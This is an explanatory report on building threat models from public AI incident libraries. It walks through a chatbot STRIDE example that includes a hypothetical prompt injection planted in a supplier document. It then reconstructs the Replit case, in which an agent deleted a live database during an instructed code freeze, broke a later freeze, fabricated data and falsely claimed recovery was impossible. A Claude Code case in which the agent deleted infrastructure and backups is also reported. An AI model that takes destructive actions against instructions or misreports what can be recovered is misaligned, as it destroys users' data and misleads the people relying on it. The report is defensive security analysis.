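# Public Case Studies of Generative AI Failures as a Source for Threat Modelling

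## How AI failures are collected, and what a threat model needs

A threat model describes a system and what could go wrong at each part of it. Software engineers write one, preferably before release, to find weak points while changes are still easy to make. Engineers who work with generative AI (models that produce text, images or computer code on request) can look for such weak points in public accounts of past failures. These accounts come from news stories, court rulings, users' posts, security researchers' write-ups and statements by the companies concerned, and several organisations collect and summarise them. How much of a threat model an engineer can build from the summaries depends on how people compile them and on what the threat model must contain.

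### Incidents, hazards and reports

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a non-profit collection of such cases. Two of the people who run it wrote its editors' manual, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), which defines an AI incident as an alleged harm or near harm "to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system played a part. The definition includes "alleged" because the editors record what sources publicly claim and do not rule on the truth of every claim. To decide whether the system played a part, they ask whether the same harm would probably have happened without it.

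The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a second collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. The harm must be injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm.

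The AIID and OECD definitions treat near misses differently. Suppose a fraudster with a cloned voice persuades someone to send money, and a bank clerk stops the transfer. AIID classes this as an incident, specifically a near harm. Under the OECD's wording it appears to be a hazard, because nobody lost anything. AIID has a separate category, the issue, for harm that has not yet occurred or that nobody has detected. It counts a case as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that a worker unplugs in time therefore qualifies, but one stopped by its own safety cut-out usually does not. As a result, AIID leaves out most cases in which a built-in safeguard worked, which are the cases engineers could use to learn which defences work.

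An incident report is one published account of an incident, and a single incident may have many reports. A case summary is the short structured account that editors write from those reports. A case library is a maintained collection of summaries, with shared labels and links to the sources. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando et al., 2025) reproduces an early AIID example, in which a machine at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. One report describes a worker in critical condition and 54 others who needed treatment, while a second lists 24 workers in hospital. AIID's summary includes the 24 but omits the larger number, which is reasonable for a single sentence. Anyone who wants to know the extent of the harm therefore has to read the reports.

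### From a news story to a numbered case

The first records in the AI Incident Database (AIID) came from web searches. According to its history page, the compilers took keywords from links they already had, searched Google for them, and read the promising results on the first three pages. Most material now arrives through a submission form. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors submit what they happen to read, though some run keyword alerts, so the database's coverage depends a good deal on their reading habits.

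An editor then checks the submission. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, the editor must read the source itself, not just a search snippet, and check whether it describes a specific event, identifies an AI system that helped to cause it, shows harm or credible near harm, and provides adequate evidence. The editor then searches for an existing record of the same event. If there is one, the editor adds the new report to it, whether that report is a second newspaper's story, a later lawsuit or a regulator's letter. Only a new event gets a new number, called an incident ID. Russo and colleagues, who propose software to help with this matching, note that editors do it by hand. Their copy of the database held 3,805 reports for 815 incidents, or between four and five reports per incident.

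For a new incident, the editor writes a title, sets a date and writes a description of about 500 characters, or roughly eighty words, covering what happened, what the AI did, who was harmed and perhaps what the company did next. The editor then labels who developed the system, who deployed it, whom it harmed, and which products or kinds of system were involved. Editors are not allowed to guess the developer from circumstantial evidence, and they leave out technical claims that the sources do not establish. These rules are sound for an archive, but they mean that a summary contains no more detail about a system's internals than the published sources, and usually less.

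Other groups add their own labels. MIT publishes a view of the AI Incident Database (AIID) in which a language model has read the raw reports and assigned each incident a severity and a list of possible causes. AIID's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* reports that the tool still misclassifies some incidents. Even when it classifies well, a "possible cause" is a model's interpretation of press coverage rather than the finding of an investigation.

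The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incident and Controversy) Repository is a similar library with a broader scope, since it also includes controversies. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and later became an open public resource. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes both AIAAIC and AIID as curated, meaning that people choose and write up the cases.

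The OECD monitor uses software instead. It starts from Event Registry, a news-monitoring service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The pipeline fetches events with AI-related tags. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The pipeline then repeats this procedure on each article and assigns the event the most common class among its articles. Another model writes the title, summary and labels from three articles by highly ranked outlets. Finally, the software finds the ten existing summaries closest in wording and meaning to the new one, and a model judges whether any of them should be grouped with it.

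New articles can be added to an event for four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events, and that it does not independently verify the articles' claims.

### What the counts are worth

AIID opened in November 2020. It held over 750 incidents at the time of *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) and, according to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, more than 1,200 in 2025. On 17 June 2026, Wang and colleagues copied both curated libraries and found 1,505 records in AIID and 2,249 in AIAAIC before removing duplicates. The libraries overlap only partly. AIAAIC had 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and AIID had 16, but only six appeared in both.

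Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and a further 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor, compared with 1,460 incidents in AIID at the time. The OECD entries include duplicates and "composite narratives", which are articles about a pattern rather than a single event, so these totals don't show that the OECD has found six times as many failures. For example, the researchers searched for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor returned 77 matches for 2025, but only three cases remained after they removed duplicates and composite narratives.

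AIID did better on duplicates, but its entries also varied in kind. Of its 12 matches for 2025, six concerned individual people, three reported safety tests and three were composites. One composite rested on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. That composite and another raised the estimated number of harms behind the 12 entries to between 10,014 and 110,025. Human review keeps one event from becoming twenty entries, but it does not guarantee that each entry stands for one event.

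Mengesha and colleagues propose that analysts stop interpreting raw counts, because a count combines three things: how readily people report a harm, how widely people use the system, and how often a given amount of use causes harm. In their framework, an analyst first defines who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count, and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, compares their growth, and labels the result "escalating", "mitigating", "concentrating" or "receding", or gives it no label.

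For the self-harm question, the group estimated that chatbots gave harmful responses in 2.4 million of about 4 million relevant American conversations in 2024, and in 4 million of about 12 million in 2025. It classified the trend as "mitigating" because the rate per conversation fell from about 60 to 33 per cent, even though total harm rose. The estimate extrapolates from OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot, and the group's own simulation gave "mitigating" a weight of only 58.6 per cent.

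The method produced no label for cyberattacks and deepfake scams, because attackers do not declare their attempts and failed attacks go unreported. There is also reporting bias, the difference between the failures that occur and those that get published. For both reasons, comparing the number of entries for two threats gives a security engineer little help in deciding which is more likely.

### The aviation model

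AIID's founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020), proposed uses for the database beyond counting incidents. McGregor argued that companies keep making the same mistakes because the field has no shared record of its failures, and that even well-meaning developers fail to imagine what can go wrong. If they could look up past failures, they would write different requirements and tests, and they could no longer plead ignorance. One of his examples is a camera system in China that mistook a photograph of a woman on the side of a bus for the woman herself and publicly shamed her for jaywalking. He suggests that engineers working on self-driving cars should include pictures of people in their safety tests.

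McGregor followed two precedents, one from computer security and one from commercial aviation. In computer security, a public list gives every known software flaw a number that everyone can cite. In aviation, airlines and regulators archive accidents and lesser incidents in a shared database, and he credits this practice with part of the 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970.

The comparison makes AI libraries look better than they are. By his own description, the aviation database indexes flight logs and expert accident investigations, whereas AIID started from articles in the popular, trade and academic press. Air accident investigators have the wreck and the flight recorder, so they can establish which parts failed, in what order, and what the crew saw on their instruments. The compilers of an AI case library have what somebody chose to publish. The company generally keeps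 the equivalent of the flight recorder, which is the system's logs, the exact text the model received, and the settings of the account it used. We therefore cannot use the aviation record to estimate how much a library of press accounts will improve safety.

McGregor's argument still holds, because some incidents are useful even without recorder data. A tester can learn from the jaywalking case without knowing how the camera system was designed, because the tester only needs the input that caused the failure. The missing data matters when an engineer wants to know which component should have stopped the failure.

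### A chatbot on paper

An architecture-level threat model describes a system's components, the data that moves between them, each component's permissions and the places where trust changes, and lists what can go wrong at each. It usually starts with a data flow diagram. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes four kinds of element in the basic diagram: external entities, processes, data stores and data flows. Engineers commonly add trust boundaries, which mark where data or commands pass between parts that they trust to different degrees.

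Take an invented example, a shop's customer-service chatbot that looks things up in the shop's documents before it answers.

| Part of the drawing | In the shop's chatbot |
|---|---|
| Outside parties | Customers; suppliers who send in product sheets |
| Processes | A web server that takes questions; a search program that finds passages; a language model, run by another company, that writes the answer |
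| Data stores | A document collection with product sheets, shop policies and staff notes; a log of conversations |
| Data flows | Product sheet to collection; question to server and on to search; question and passages together to the model; answer back to the customer |
| Trust boundaries | Between the internet and the shop's server; between the shop and the model company; inside the collection, between text by staff and text by suppliers |
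| Permissions | The search program may read every document; suppliers may add sheets; customers may read only what the chatbot shows them |

Once the drawing is done, the analyst goes through it with a checklist. The best known is Microsoft's STRIDE, which stands for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering (altering data), repudiation (denying an act that nobody can prove), information disclosure, denial of service (making the system unavailable) and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have).

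Tampering applies to the document collection because suppliers can write to it. A supplier could send a sheet falsely claiming that a rival's heater catches fire. The search program would find the claim, and the model would repeat it to customers in the shop's name. The analyst records this threat to the collection and proposes a remedy, such as having a member of staff read each sheet before it is added.

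Information disclosure applies to the search program, which can read staff notes. For example, a customer asks about a late delivery, the closest passage is a note about another customer's complaint, and the answer includes it. Nobody attacked the system, so this is a no-adversary failure, but STRIDE still covers it because an accidental leak takes the same path as a deliberate one. If the model had instead invented a five-year warranty, the customer could still lose money, but none of the six STRIDE categories would fit well.

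Drawings of real systems are bigger. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied a system at a small or medium-sized company that reads customers' e-mails and writes market reports. It has 10 processes, 3 of which use a language model, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. They applied three newer methods intended for AI systems, one of which draws on attack collections such as MITRE ATLAS, and found that the methods offered limited support for threats from the software supply chain and from human behaviour. Earlier research that they cite found that STRIDE is time-consuming and that analysts using it tend to miss threats. Analysts can use past failures to add entries that the checklist did not prompt.

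### Prompt injection and agents

Prompt injection is text that a language model receives as data but follows as an instruction. It needs separate treatment because it depends on how language models take in text. The shop's model receives the shop's standing instructions, the customer's question and the retrieved passages as one run of text, and nothing in that arrangement reliably stops it from following instructions in a passage. Prompt injection heads the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a threat list that security practitioners maintain.

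In the shop, a supplier's sheet could contain an instruction to add any staff notes the model has received to its answer. In STRIDE's terms, the attack begins as tampering and ends as information disclosure. It crosses the boundary inside the document collection. An analyst who had drawn only a single line around the shop's server would not have marked that boundary.

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools such as a browser, a database connection or a shell (a program that runs typed commands), so it can do more harm than a system that only answers. If the shop lets its chatbot issue refunds, the drawing gains a flow into the payment system and a permission to move money, and an injected sentence can now make the shop lose money.

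Agents also take actions that nobody requested. Wang and colleagues include the case of a journalist who asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs nearby. Operator bought a dozen on his card for about $31. A threat modeller can use these facts to draw the user, the agent and the payment flow on a diagram, but can't tell from them where the card details were stored or what confirmation step, if any, came between finding the eggs and buying them.

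Wang and colleagues encountered this gap when they tried to compare their 695 incidents by how the agents had been set up. Reports rarely documented approval requirements, persistence, background execution or the scope of permitted actions consistently enough for that comparison. They instead used only two levels of autonomy, low and high, based on whether a person took part in each of the agent's contributions.

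### Harm suffered and harm shown to be possible

Public accounts also mix realised harm, a consequence that a real party suffered, with demonstrated capability, a failure or exploit that someone has shown to be possible but that has no documented victim. AIID tries to separate the two. Atherton and McGregor class a security researcher's proof of concept as an issue, which can become an incident once an attacker uses the weakness or a real target comes close to harm. AIID's self-harm matches still include three safety tests, so the separation is imperfect in practice.

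A threat model can use both, provided the analyst labels them. A demonstration proves that a path through the system existed in the version tested, under the tester's conditions, and says nothing about how often anyone takes it. A realised harm proves that the consequence matters to somebody, but the published account may leave the path obscure. In either case the analyst will want the following, which a news story seldom states:

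- the model and version, and the standing instructions it ran under
- everything else in the text the model received at the moment of failure, and who had written each piece
- which tools the system could call, under whose account, and with what rights to read, write, delete or pay
- who could put material into each data store
- whether a person had to approve the action, and whether software enforced that rule or the instructions merely asked for it
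- which safeguards were in place, and whether they failed, were switched off or never applied
- what the logs show about the order of events, as against what the user or the model said afterwards
- what ran in the background or carried over from earlier sessions
- whether anyone could undo the action, and from what backup
- how often the same set-up had done the same task without trouble

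## The Replit database deletion: building a threat model from public accounts

Replit runs a platform where people build software by describing it in ordinary language, which its users call vibe coding. An AI agent writes the code, runs it and works on the database behind it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was using the agent to build an application around a database of business contacts. On 18 July he reported on X that the agent had deleted the live production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion two days later, and neither man blamed an attacker.

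The case makes a good exercise because the two sides' accounts leave gaps and the press versions disagree on points that matter to an engineer. The nine steps below lead from such accounts to an architecture-level threat model. The sequence is new and no standard prescribes it, but most of the steps borrow from published work. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalogue of 487 public records of agent failures and exploits, and several steps follow its rules for evidence.

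1. Rank the sources by what each could have observed. Kumar and colleagues prefer the vendor, researcher, court or regulator where an account originated, and accept a secondary report only at lower confidence.
2. Write a timeline that attributes every statement. AIID's editors do this in miniature with the word "reportedly".
3. Mark each statement as stated, inferred or unknown. The registry requires a supporting quotation for every record and marks a field as missing where the source does not settle it.
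4. Draw the components, and keep the supported ones apart from the inferred ones. Data flow diagrams supply the notation.
5. Mark permissions and trust boundaries on the same drawing.
6. Name the trigger, the missing or failed control, and the consequence. The registry has fields for how an event began, which safeguards the sources describe and what followed.
7. Restate the threat without product names. Kumar and colleagues do something close to this when they sort free descriptions of how events began into eight families.
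8. List rival causes and the evidence that would decide between them. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, tie each type of cause to the information that can test it.
9. Check whether the threat transfers to another system by checking its preconditions. McGregor's case for reusing past failures supplies the aim, and the test of preconditions is an addition.

### Who could have seen what

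Lemkin's posts are the best evidence of the agent's messages, the state of his application and the result of his attempt at recovery, because he saw all three himself. Masad and his staff could see inside Replit's platform, which Lemkin could not, but they also had a product to defend. SaaStr published its own undated account after Replit had announced its repairs. That account is most useful for showing what SaaStr had assumed about the set-up.

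Lemkin's screenshots of the agent's messages establish what he read but prove little about what the software did. The output reads like a confession. Fortune (2025) quotes one line as "I destroyed months of work in seconds", and the output also attributed the deletion to panic. However, when a user asks a language model why it did something, the model generates a plausible explanation and may do so without checking a log. The agent's output also included a claim that nobody could recover the data, which turned out to be false. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent's account of the deletion.

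Two of the press reports add evidence of their own. *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (The Register, 2025) quotes Lemkin's posts with their dates, and *Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It* (The Cyber Express, 2025) includes a statement from a Replit spokesperson. The Cyber Express headline is wrong, though, because Lemkin reported losing a database, not code.

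Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* makes a worse error in reporting that Replit had no rollback feature and that everything was lost. But it also quotes an agent message naming the file that contained the freeze instruction, which is one of the most useful details in the record. An analyst who ranked only whole outlets would probably have discarded that detail, so analysts have to rank individual claims.

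The case libraries come last because they depend on the press. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* is based on five press reports and hedges nearly every verb. The OECD's software-written *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) gives "permanent data loss" as a reason for classing the event as an incident, although Lemkin had posted on 19 July that the rollback worked.

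### A timeline with names attached

- 11 July: Replit's *July 11, 2025* (2025), a set of release notes, describes replit.md, a file that guides the agent on a project's preferences, coding style and architecture.
- 17 July: Lemkin writes that he has run up $607.70 in charges beyond his $25 monthly plan and is not even angry about it, according to The Register.
- 17 or 18 July: the agent deletes the database, by Lemkin's account.
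- 18 July: Lemkin complains that the agent has been producing fake data, fake reports and false statements about a test of the code. He then reports the deletion.
- 19 July: Lemkin writes that the agent had ruled out a database rollback and that the rollback worked anyway.
- 20 July: Lemkin orders another freeze and reports that the agent broke it within seconds. Masad replies on X. NDTV reproduces his post, in which he writes that an agent "in development" deleted production data, and reports his promise of a refund and a post-mortem.
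- 1 August: Replit's *August 1, 2025* (2025) announces that the agent can now consult Replit's documentation, and that a new database screen makes development and production databases easier to tell apart.
- 8 August: Replit (2025) adds suggestions about when to roll back.

The date of the deletion is uncertain because the dates and day numbers in Lemkin's posts are hard to reconcile. AIID gives 18 July. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reproduces a post from that date, headed "Day 9", which puts the deletion at the end of the previous day. But The Register quotes a "Day 7" post from 17 July.

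The day's difference matters mainly because it bears on where Lemkin was at the time. In one post he wonders whether Replit deleted the database "between my last session and now". An extract from *Fast Company*'s interview with Masad, included in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, describes Lemkin ordering the freeze and later returning to find the records gone. If he was away, a compulsory approval step would have held the command until he came back. It might have helped less if he was at the keyboard, because he may have seen the command run without recognising it.

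Tracing each claim to its source also separates the agent's fabrication of data from its deletion of the database, which the press combined. SFist (2025) and the OECD's record both describe the agent as fabricating data to cover up the deletion. In The Register's account, the complaints about fake data come before the deletion, and Lemkin mentions a database of 4,000 fictional people separately, in a video about the agent's other errors. He did write that the agent "hid and lied about it", but the false message about recovery is enough to explain that complaint.

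Public accounts differ on what the eleven warnings in capital letters were about. SaaStr connects them with the code freeze. In The Register, Lemkin's remark that he told the agent eleven times "not to do this" comes directly after the passage about fictional people, so he may have meant the invented records. A threat model can include his repeated instructions, but it shouldn't treat them as eleven warnings against deleting the database.

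### Stated, inferred, unknown

The reported size of the loss shows why an analyst should trace a claim to its origin before counting the sources that repeat it. SaaStr gives 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Fortune and Gizmodo print rounded versions, and The Cyber Express attributes the numbers to Lemkin. Tom's Hardware quotes them from the agent's message. All these accounts may therefore repeat one unverified line of model output. The figures are plausible, and SaaStr repeated them later without correction, but an analyst should label them only as "stated".

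Several accounts support the claim that a single database served both development and live use. SaaStr says so, and Masad implies it in his post. When Replit later announced separate databases, it said that apps on the platform had until then used one database for both. The aggregator PulseAugur reproduces the opening lines of that announcement, which include this statement. The spokesperson told The Cyber Express that separation had previously "required manual configuration by the developer". These statements are consistent if the single database was the default and a knowledgeable user could change it. SaaStr admits it had never imagined such an arrangement.

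The public accounts strongly suggest that the freeze was only a piece of text. The message in Hackaday refers to a directive in replit.md against changes without permission, and Replit's release notes describe that file as guidance for the agent. SaaStr adds that nobody could enforce a true freeze on the platform, and no source describes the agent breaking a lock.

The Stack pointed out that Replit's "quick start" documentation already stated that a rollback reverses database changes. Lemkin could have looked this up, but he believed the agent at first. Masad's explanation, in TechTarget, is that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while the *Fast Company* extract credits Replit. Both can be right if he started the rollback and Replit's stored copy supplied the records. Nobody has published a comparison of the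 records before and after, so it is unknown whether all of them were recovered.

The exact command that deleted the database is not firmly established. Hackaday blames a database push, which changes a database's tables to match a description in the code and can remove tables missing from that description. This would explain how a routine development command could empty a live database, but the only visible evidence for it is the agent's conversation with Lemkin.

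### Drawing the platform

The accounts support seven elements for a data flow diagram. Lemkin is the outside party, and the agent and the running application are processes. The data stores are the project's code, the instruction file, the database and the checkpoints, which are saved earlier states of the project. Instructions flow from Lemkin and the instruction file to the agent. Commands flow from the agent to the database, and query results flow back. During a rollback, data flows from a checkpoint into the database.

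The agent must also have reached the database through something, presumably a shell or a database tool with a stored password. No source describes this element, so the diagram shows it with a dotted line. The diagram also shows a filter on the agent's commands with a dotted line, because no account mentions one, but one may have existed and let the command through.

The agent's messages describe query results, so it could read the production database, and the deletion shows that it could also delete data there. It is unknown whether it could delete checkpoints too, which matters to an engineer who relies on them as the last defence. According to its output, it had destroyed every version of the database, but the successful rollback shows that at least one survived. The agent may have lacked permission to delete the checkpoints, or it may never have tried.

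Developers ordinarily put a trust boundary between development, where mistakes do little damage, and production, but this project had none. Masad's phrase "in development" describes where the agent was supposed to be working, but the two environments shared a database, so working in development did not restrict the agent's access to production data.

Wang and colleagues also found too little detail about permissions, and Kumar and colleagues left the privileges of agents' tools and the performance of safeguards out of their main analysis for the same reason. The Replit case is better documented than most only because the company described the earlier setup when it announced a fix. But a fix is imperfect evidence of a cause, since companies also fix what customers complain about. For example, Replit promised a planning mode in which the agent cannot change anything, but SaaStr noted that this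 would still not enforce a freeze.

### Trigger, control and consequence

According to both SaaStr and Gizmodo, the agent ran its destructive command after its queries returned no results. This detail also appears to come from the agent's own explanation, so the threat model should record the empty result as a reported trigger.

The written freeze failed. Two other controls were missing: a separate production database, and an enforced block or approval step for destructive commands. Rollback worked, but a false message that it wouldn't almost kept Lemkin from using it.

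He lost the use of his records for a day or two, and whatever time the recovery took. This was realised harm, but much milder than the summaries suggest. AIID's record refers to "significant data loss" and Kumar and colleagues to "real data loss", and neither mentions that the rollback succeeded.

Without product names, the case contains two threats:

- An agent that works on a test version of a system holds credentials that also reach live data. Only an instruction in its input forbids it to change anything. After an unexpected reading it issues a destructive command, and the command runs.
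- After a failure, the agent generates a false statement about whether recovery is possible, and the person in charge acts on it.

The deletion and the agent's false advice deserve separate entries in the threat model because fixing one would not fix the other. The remedies are to separate the databases to guard against deletion and to give the agent better documentation to reduce false advice.

The neutral wording also helps an engineer find related cases. AIID's page for the incident lists other incidents with similar text, including a security robot that fell into a fountain and a chess channel that YouTube banned by mistake. A human editor added the relevant case, in which Google's Gemini command-line agent reportedly deleted a user's files after misinterpreting a sequence of commands. The general form of the first threat covers much of this case, even though it involved no code freeze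 or database.

### Rival causes and the records that would separate them

Ezell and colleagues took their approach from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where analysts trace a chain of causes from an organisation's practices down to an individual error. For AI agents, they divide these causes into three types.

System factors are design and development choices that stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data and human feedback, the learning method, the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding, the code that passes text and commands between the model and its tools. Contextual factors are specific to the job: how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information it received. Cognitive errors are visible faults in the agent's behaviour, which the framework sorts by function into observation, understanding, decision-making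 and the execution of actions. Ezell and colleagues stress that these labels do not imply a human-like mind. Cognitive errors lead most directly to the harm, and system and contextual factors give rise to them.

Applied to Replit, the framework yields at least four explanations that fit the published facts:

- The freeze instruction reached the model, and the model generated the command anyway. This would be an error of decision-making. The complete text that the model received just before the command would support or exclude it.
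- The instruction was missing from that text, perhaps because the scaffolding had shortened a long conversation. The same record would show the gap, and the scaffolding's own logs would show how it arose.
- The model treated the database as an empty test copy, which would be an error of understanding. Its reasoning trace (the intermediate text that some models generate before acting) might show this, together with the name of the database as the tool displayed it.
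- The records had already gone when the agent ran its queries, because of an earlier command or a fault in the platform. The database's transaction log, with times, would settle the order of events.

The press gives the last of these little attention, although the agent's reported explanation gives reason to consider it. If the database looked empty before the destructive command, the queries may have failed or gone to the wrong place, or an earlier step may have done the damage. Masad confirms in his post that the agent deleted production data, but he doesn't specify which action did it.

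Reasoning traces would help answer several of these questions, but Ezell and colleagues warn that a trace does not always reflect the process that produced the model's action. The transaction log does not have this problem, because the database writes it regardless of what the model generates.

Investigators using the framework need three classes of information, and the public record of this case covers them unevenly.

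Activity logs should record every input and output of the model and the code around it, with timestamps. The public record of this incident includes screenshots of some messages, a few quoted instructions and the dates of Lemkin's posts. It lacks the standing instructions, the full conversation, the reasoning traces and the sequence of commands. Most of the public messages were written after the deletion, when Lemkin was asking for an explanation.

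More of the system documentation is public. Replit's release notes and user guides explain what the instruction file was for and what a rollback covered. Ezell and colleagues also want the exact model version, its settings and a log of changes to the scaffolding, but neither SaaStr's account nor the spokesperson's statement names the model.

An investigator would want to know the identity and version of each of the agent's tools, the actions it permits, how the agent got access to it, and its state before and after the event. The public reports show that the agent could change the live database, and they give a reported number of records. They do not include which account the agent used or what errors the database returned.

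The public material is therefore strongest on contextual factors, especially excessive access, and weakest on cognitive errors, which the headlines focused on. Replit may have held most of the missing records. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it when an investigation needs them, since deleting logs too soon can make an investigation impossible. Masad promised a post-mortem, but AIID's record contains only the five press reports.

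An engineer can act on the first threat without knowing which of the four explanations is correct. All four assume that an agent doing development work, or some fault during that work, could reach live data, and a separate production database guards against most versions of each. The correct explanation matters more to someone who plans to rely on clearer instructions, because clearer wording might help if the model misread the freeze instruction but would be useless if the model never received it.

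### The finished model, and a system that it does not fit

| Step | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources | Lemkin for what he saw; Replit for the platform; the agent's messages only for what they displayed | Analyst's judgement |
| 2. Timeline | Deletion on 17 or 18 July; rollback by 19 July; Replit's reply on 20 July | Stated; hour unknown |
| 3. Weakest statements | Cause of the command; number of records; completeness of recovery | Unverified or unknown |
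| 4. Components | User, agent, application, code, instruction file, one shared database, checkpoints | Stated |
| | Command tool and stored password | Inferred |
| 5. Permissions and boundaries | Agent could delete live data; no boundary between development and production | Stated |
| | Agent's rights over checkpoints | Unknown |
| 6. Trigger, control, consequence | Empty query result; freeze existed only as text; records unavailable until rollback | Trigger reported; control inferred; consequence stated |
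| 7. General threat | Agent with live credentials runs a destructive command that only an instruction forbids | Restatement |
| 8. Rival causes | Instruction ignored, instruction missing, database misidentified, data already gone | Undecided |
| 9. Preconditions | Agent can run destructive commands; its credentials reach live data; no software blocks them or requires approval | First two stated; third inferred |

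An engineer can check another system for the preconditions in the last row. Suppose a city library uses a coding agent to maintain its events website. The agent can run any command in its workspace, including commands that delete tables. No software enforces an approval step, and the library's only freeze is a sentence in an instruction file. Two of the three preconditions hold, but the agent works on a copy of the database that the library renews each night, and it has no password for the live one. A staff member publishes finished changes through a separate program.

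The deletion threat does not transfer in its original form, because the agent could wipe only the copy and the library would lose at most a day's development work. The engineer should still check for indirect routes before removing the threat. The publishing program can change the live database, so if the agent writes a harmful change to the tables and an employee publishes it without noticing, the live data is deleted a day later. A developer who pastes the live password into the agent's workspace to chase a bug would immediately give the agent the direct access that the original threat requires. The threat of false recovery advice transfers whichever passwords the agent has, because it requires only that somebody trusts the agent after a failure.

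Both indirect routes have counterparts in Replit's repaired platform. According to Replit's current documentation, a published app gets its own production database, and publishing applies structural changes from the development tables to it. The documentation also tells users to check for a database connection they added themselves, since the app may be using that one instead. The spokesperson gave an assurance in 2025 that the agent "cannot modify production data under any circumstance", but in the same statement advised caution with external resources. In one of the documentation's example prompts, the user asks the agent to run a read-only query on the production database. The new boundary thus stops the agent from writing directly to production data but still lets it read that data, so information disclosure remains a threat.

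The same preconditions recurred in 2026 with another company's agent. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Code ran destructive commands in Terraform, a tool that creates and removes servers and databases, while Alexey Grigorev was moving a website. The commands removed the production infrastructure and the backups. Fortune (2026) reports that users can require Claude Code to ask before certain actions, but some prefer to let it proceed to save time. Whether an agent needs approval can therefore depend on one user's settings, which a threat model of the product alone would miss. As reported, this case is worse than Replit's because the backups were deleted too. But the OECD's entry is machine-written, like the one that called SaaStr's loss permanent, so an analyst should check the extent of the loss against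 Grigorev's own account.

### Why an attacker-centred checklist can miss it

The agent in Lemkin's project already had the permissions it needed to delete the database. Nobody had impersonated a user, and the agent had gained no new permissions. Security reviewers often begin by asking who would want to harm the system and how they would get in, which in this case would lead them to outsiders, stolen passwords and hostile text in the data. An analyst looking for places where untrusted data crosses a boundary would have found nothing suspicious in an empty query result, and the boundary that mattered was missing from the system diagram because Replit had not built it.

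An analyst can identify the deletion with STRIDE, as with the shop chatbot's accidental leak, if they read its categories as effects. The agent destroyed data, which resembles tampering, and the records became unavailable, which is the effect of a denial of service. An analyst who looks for an attacker in each category and moves on after finding none will miss it. The false statement about recovery, like the shop chatbot's invented warranty, fits the categories poorly.

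The same problem affects the choice of defences. A prompt injection filter would have had nothing to detect here, and an agent could pass every test that uses hostile text and still delete a database after an ordinary instruction. Kumar and colleagues put 92 of their 487 records in a separate class for safety failures with no adversary-supplied trigger.

Adding one question to the review fixes much of this. For each permission on the diagram, the analyst asks what would happen if its holder used it at the wrong time or on the wrong target, whatever the reason. Asking this about the agent's permission to delete tables draws attention to the shared database. The answer also helps defend against attackers, because an injected instruction would have used the same credentials and reached the same records.

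## The Air Canada chatbot: a known harm and an unknown system

In the Replit case, the main parts of the system are clear enough to diagram, although the cause of the deletion is in doubt. In the Air Canada case, a tribunal valued to the cent one passenger's loss from the website chatbot's wrong answer, but no public record establishes what kind of software produced it.

The best source is the decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case from documents alone. The passenger had to show that each part of the claim was more likely true than not. All sums below are in Canadian dollars.

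### From the question to the award

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the chatbot's answer, which Moffatt saved as a screenshot, passengers who "have already travelled" could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue by completing a refund form. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page on the airline's site, where the policy excluded requests made after the journey.

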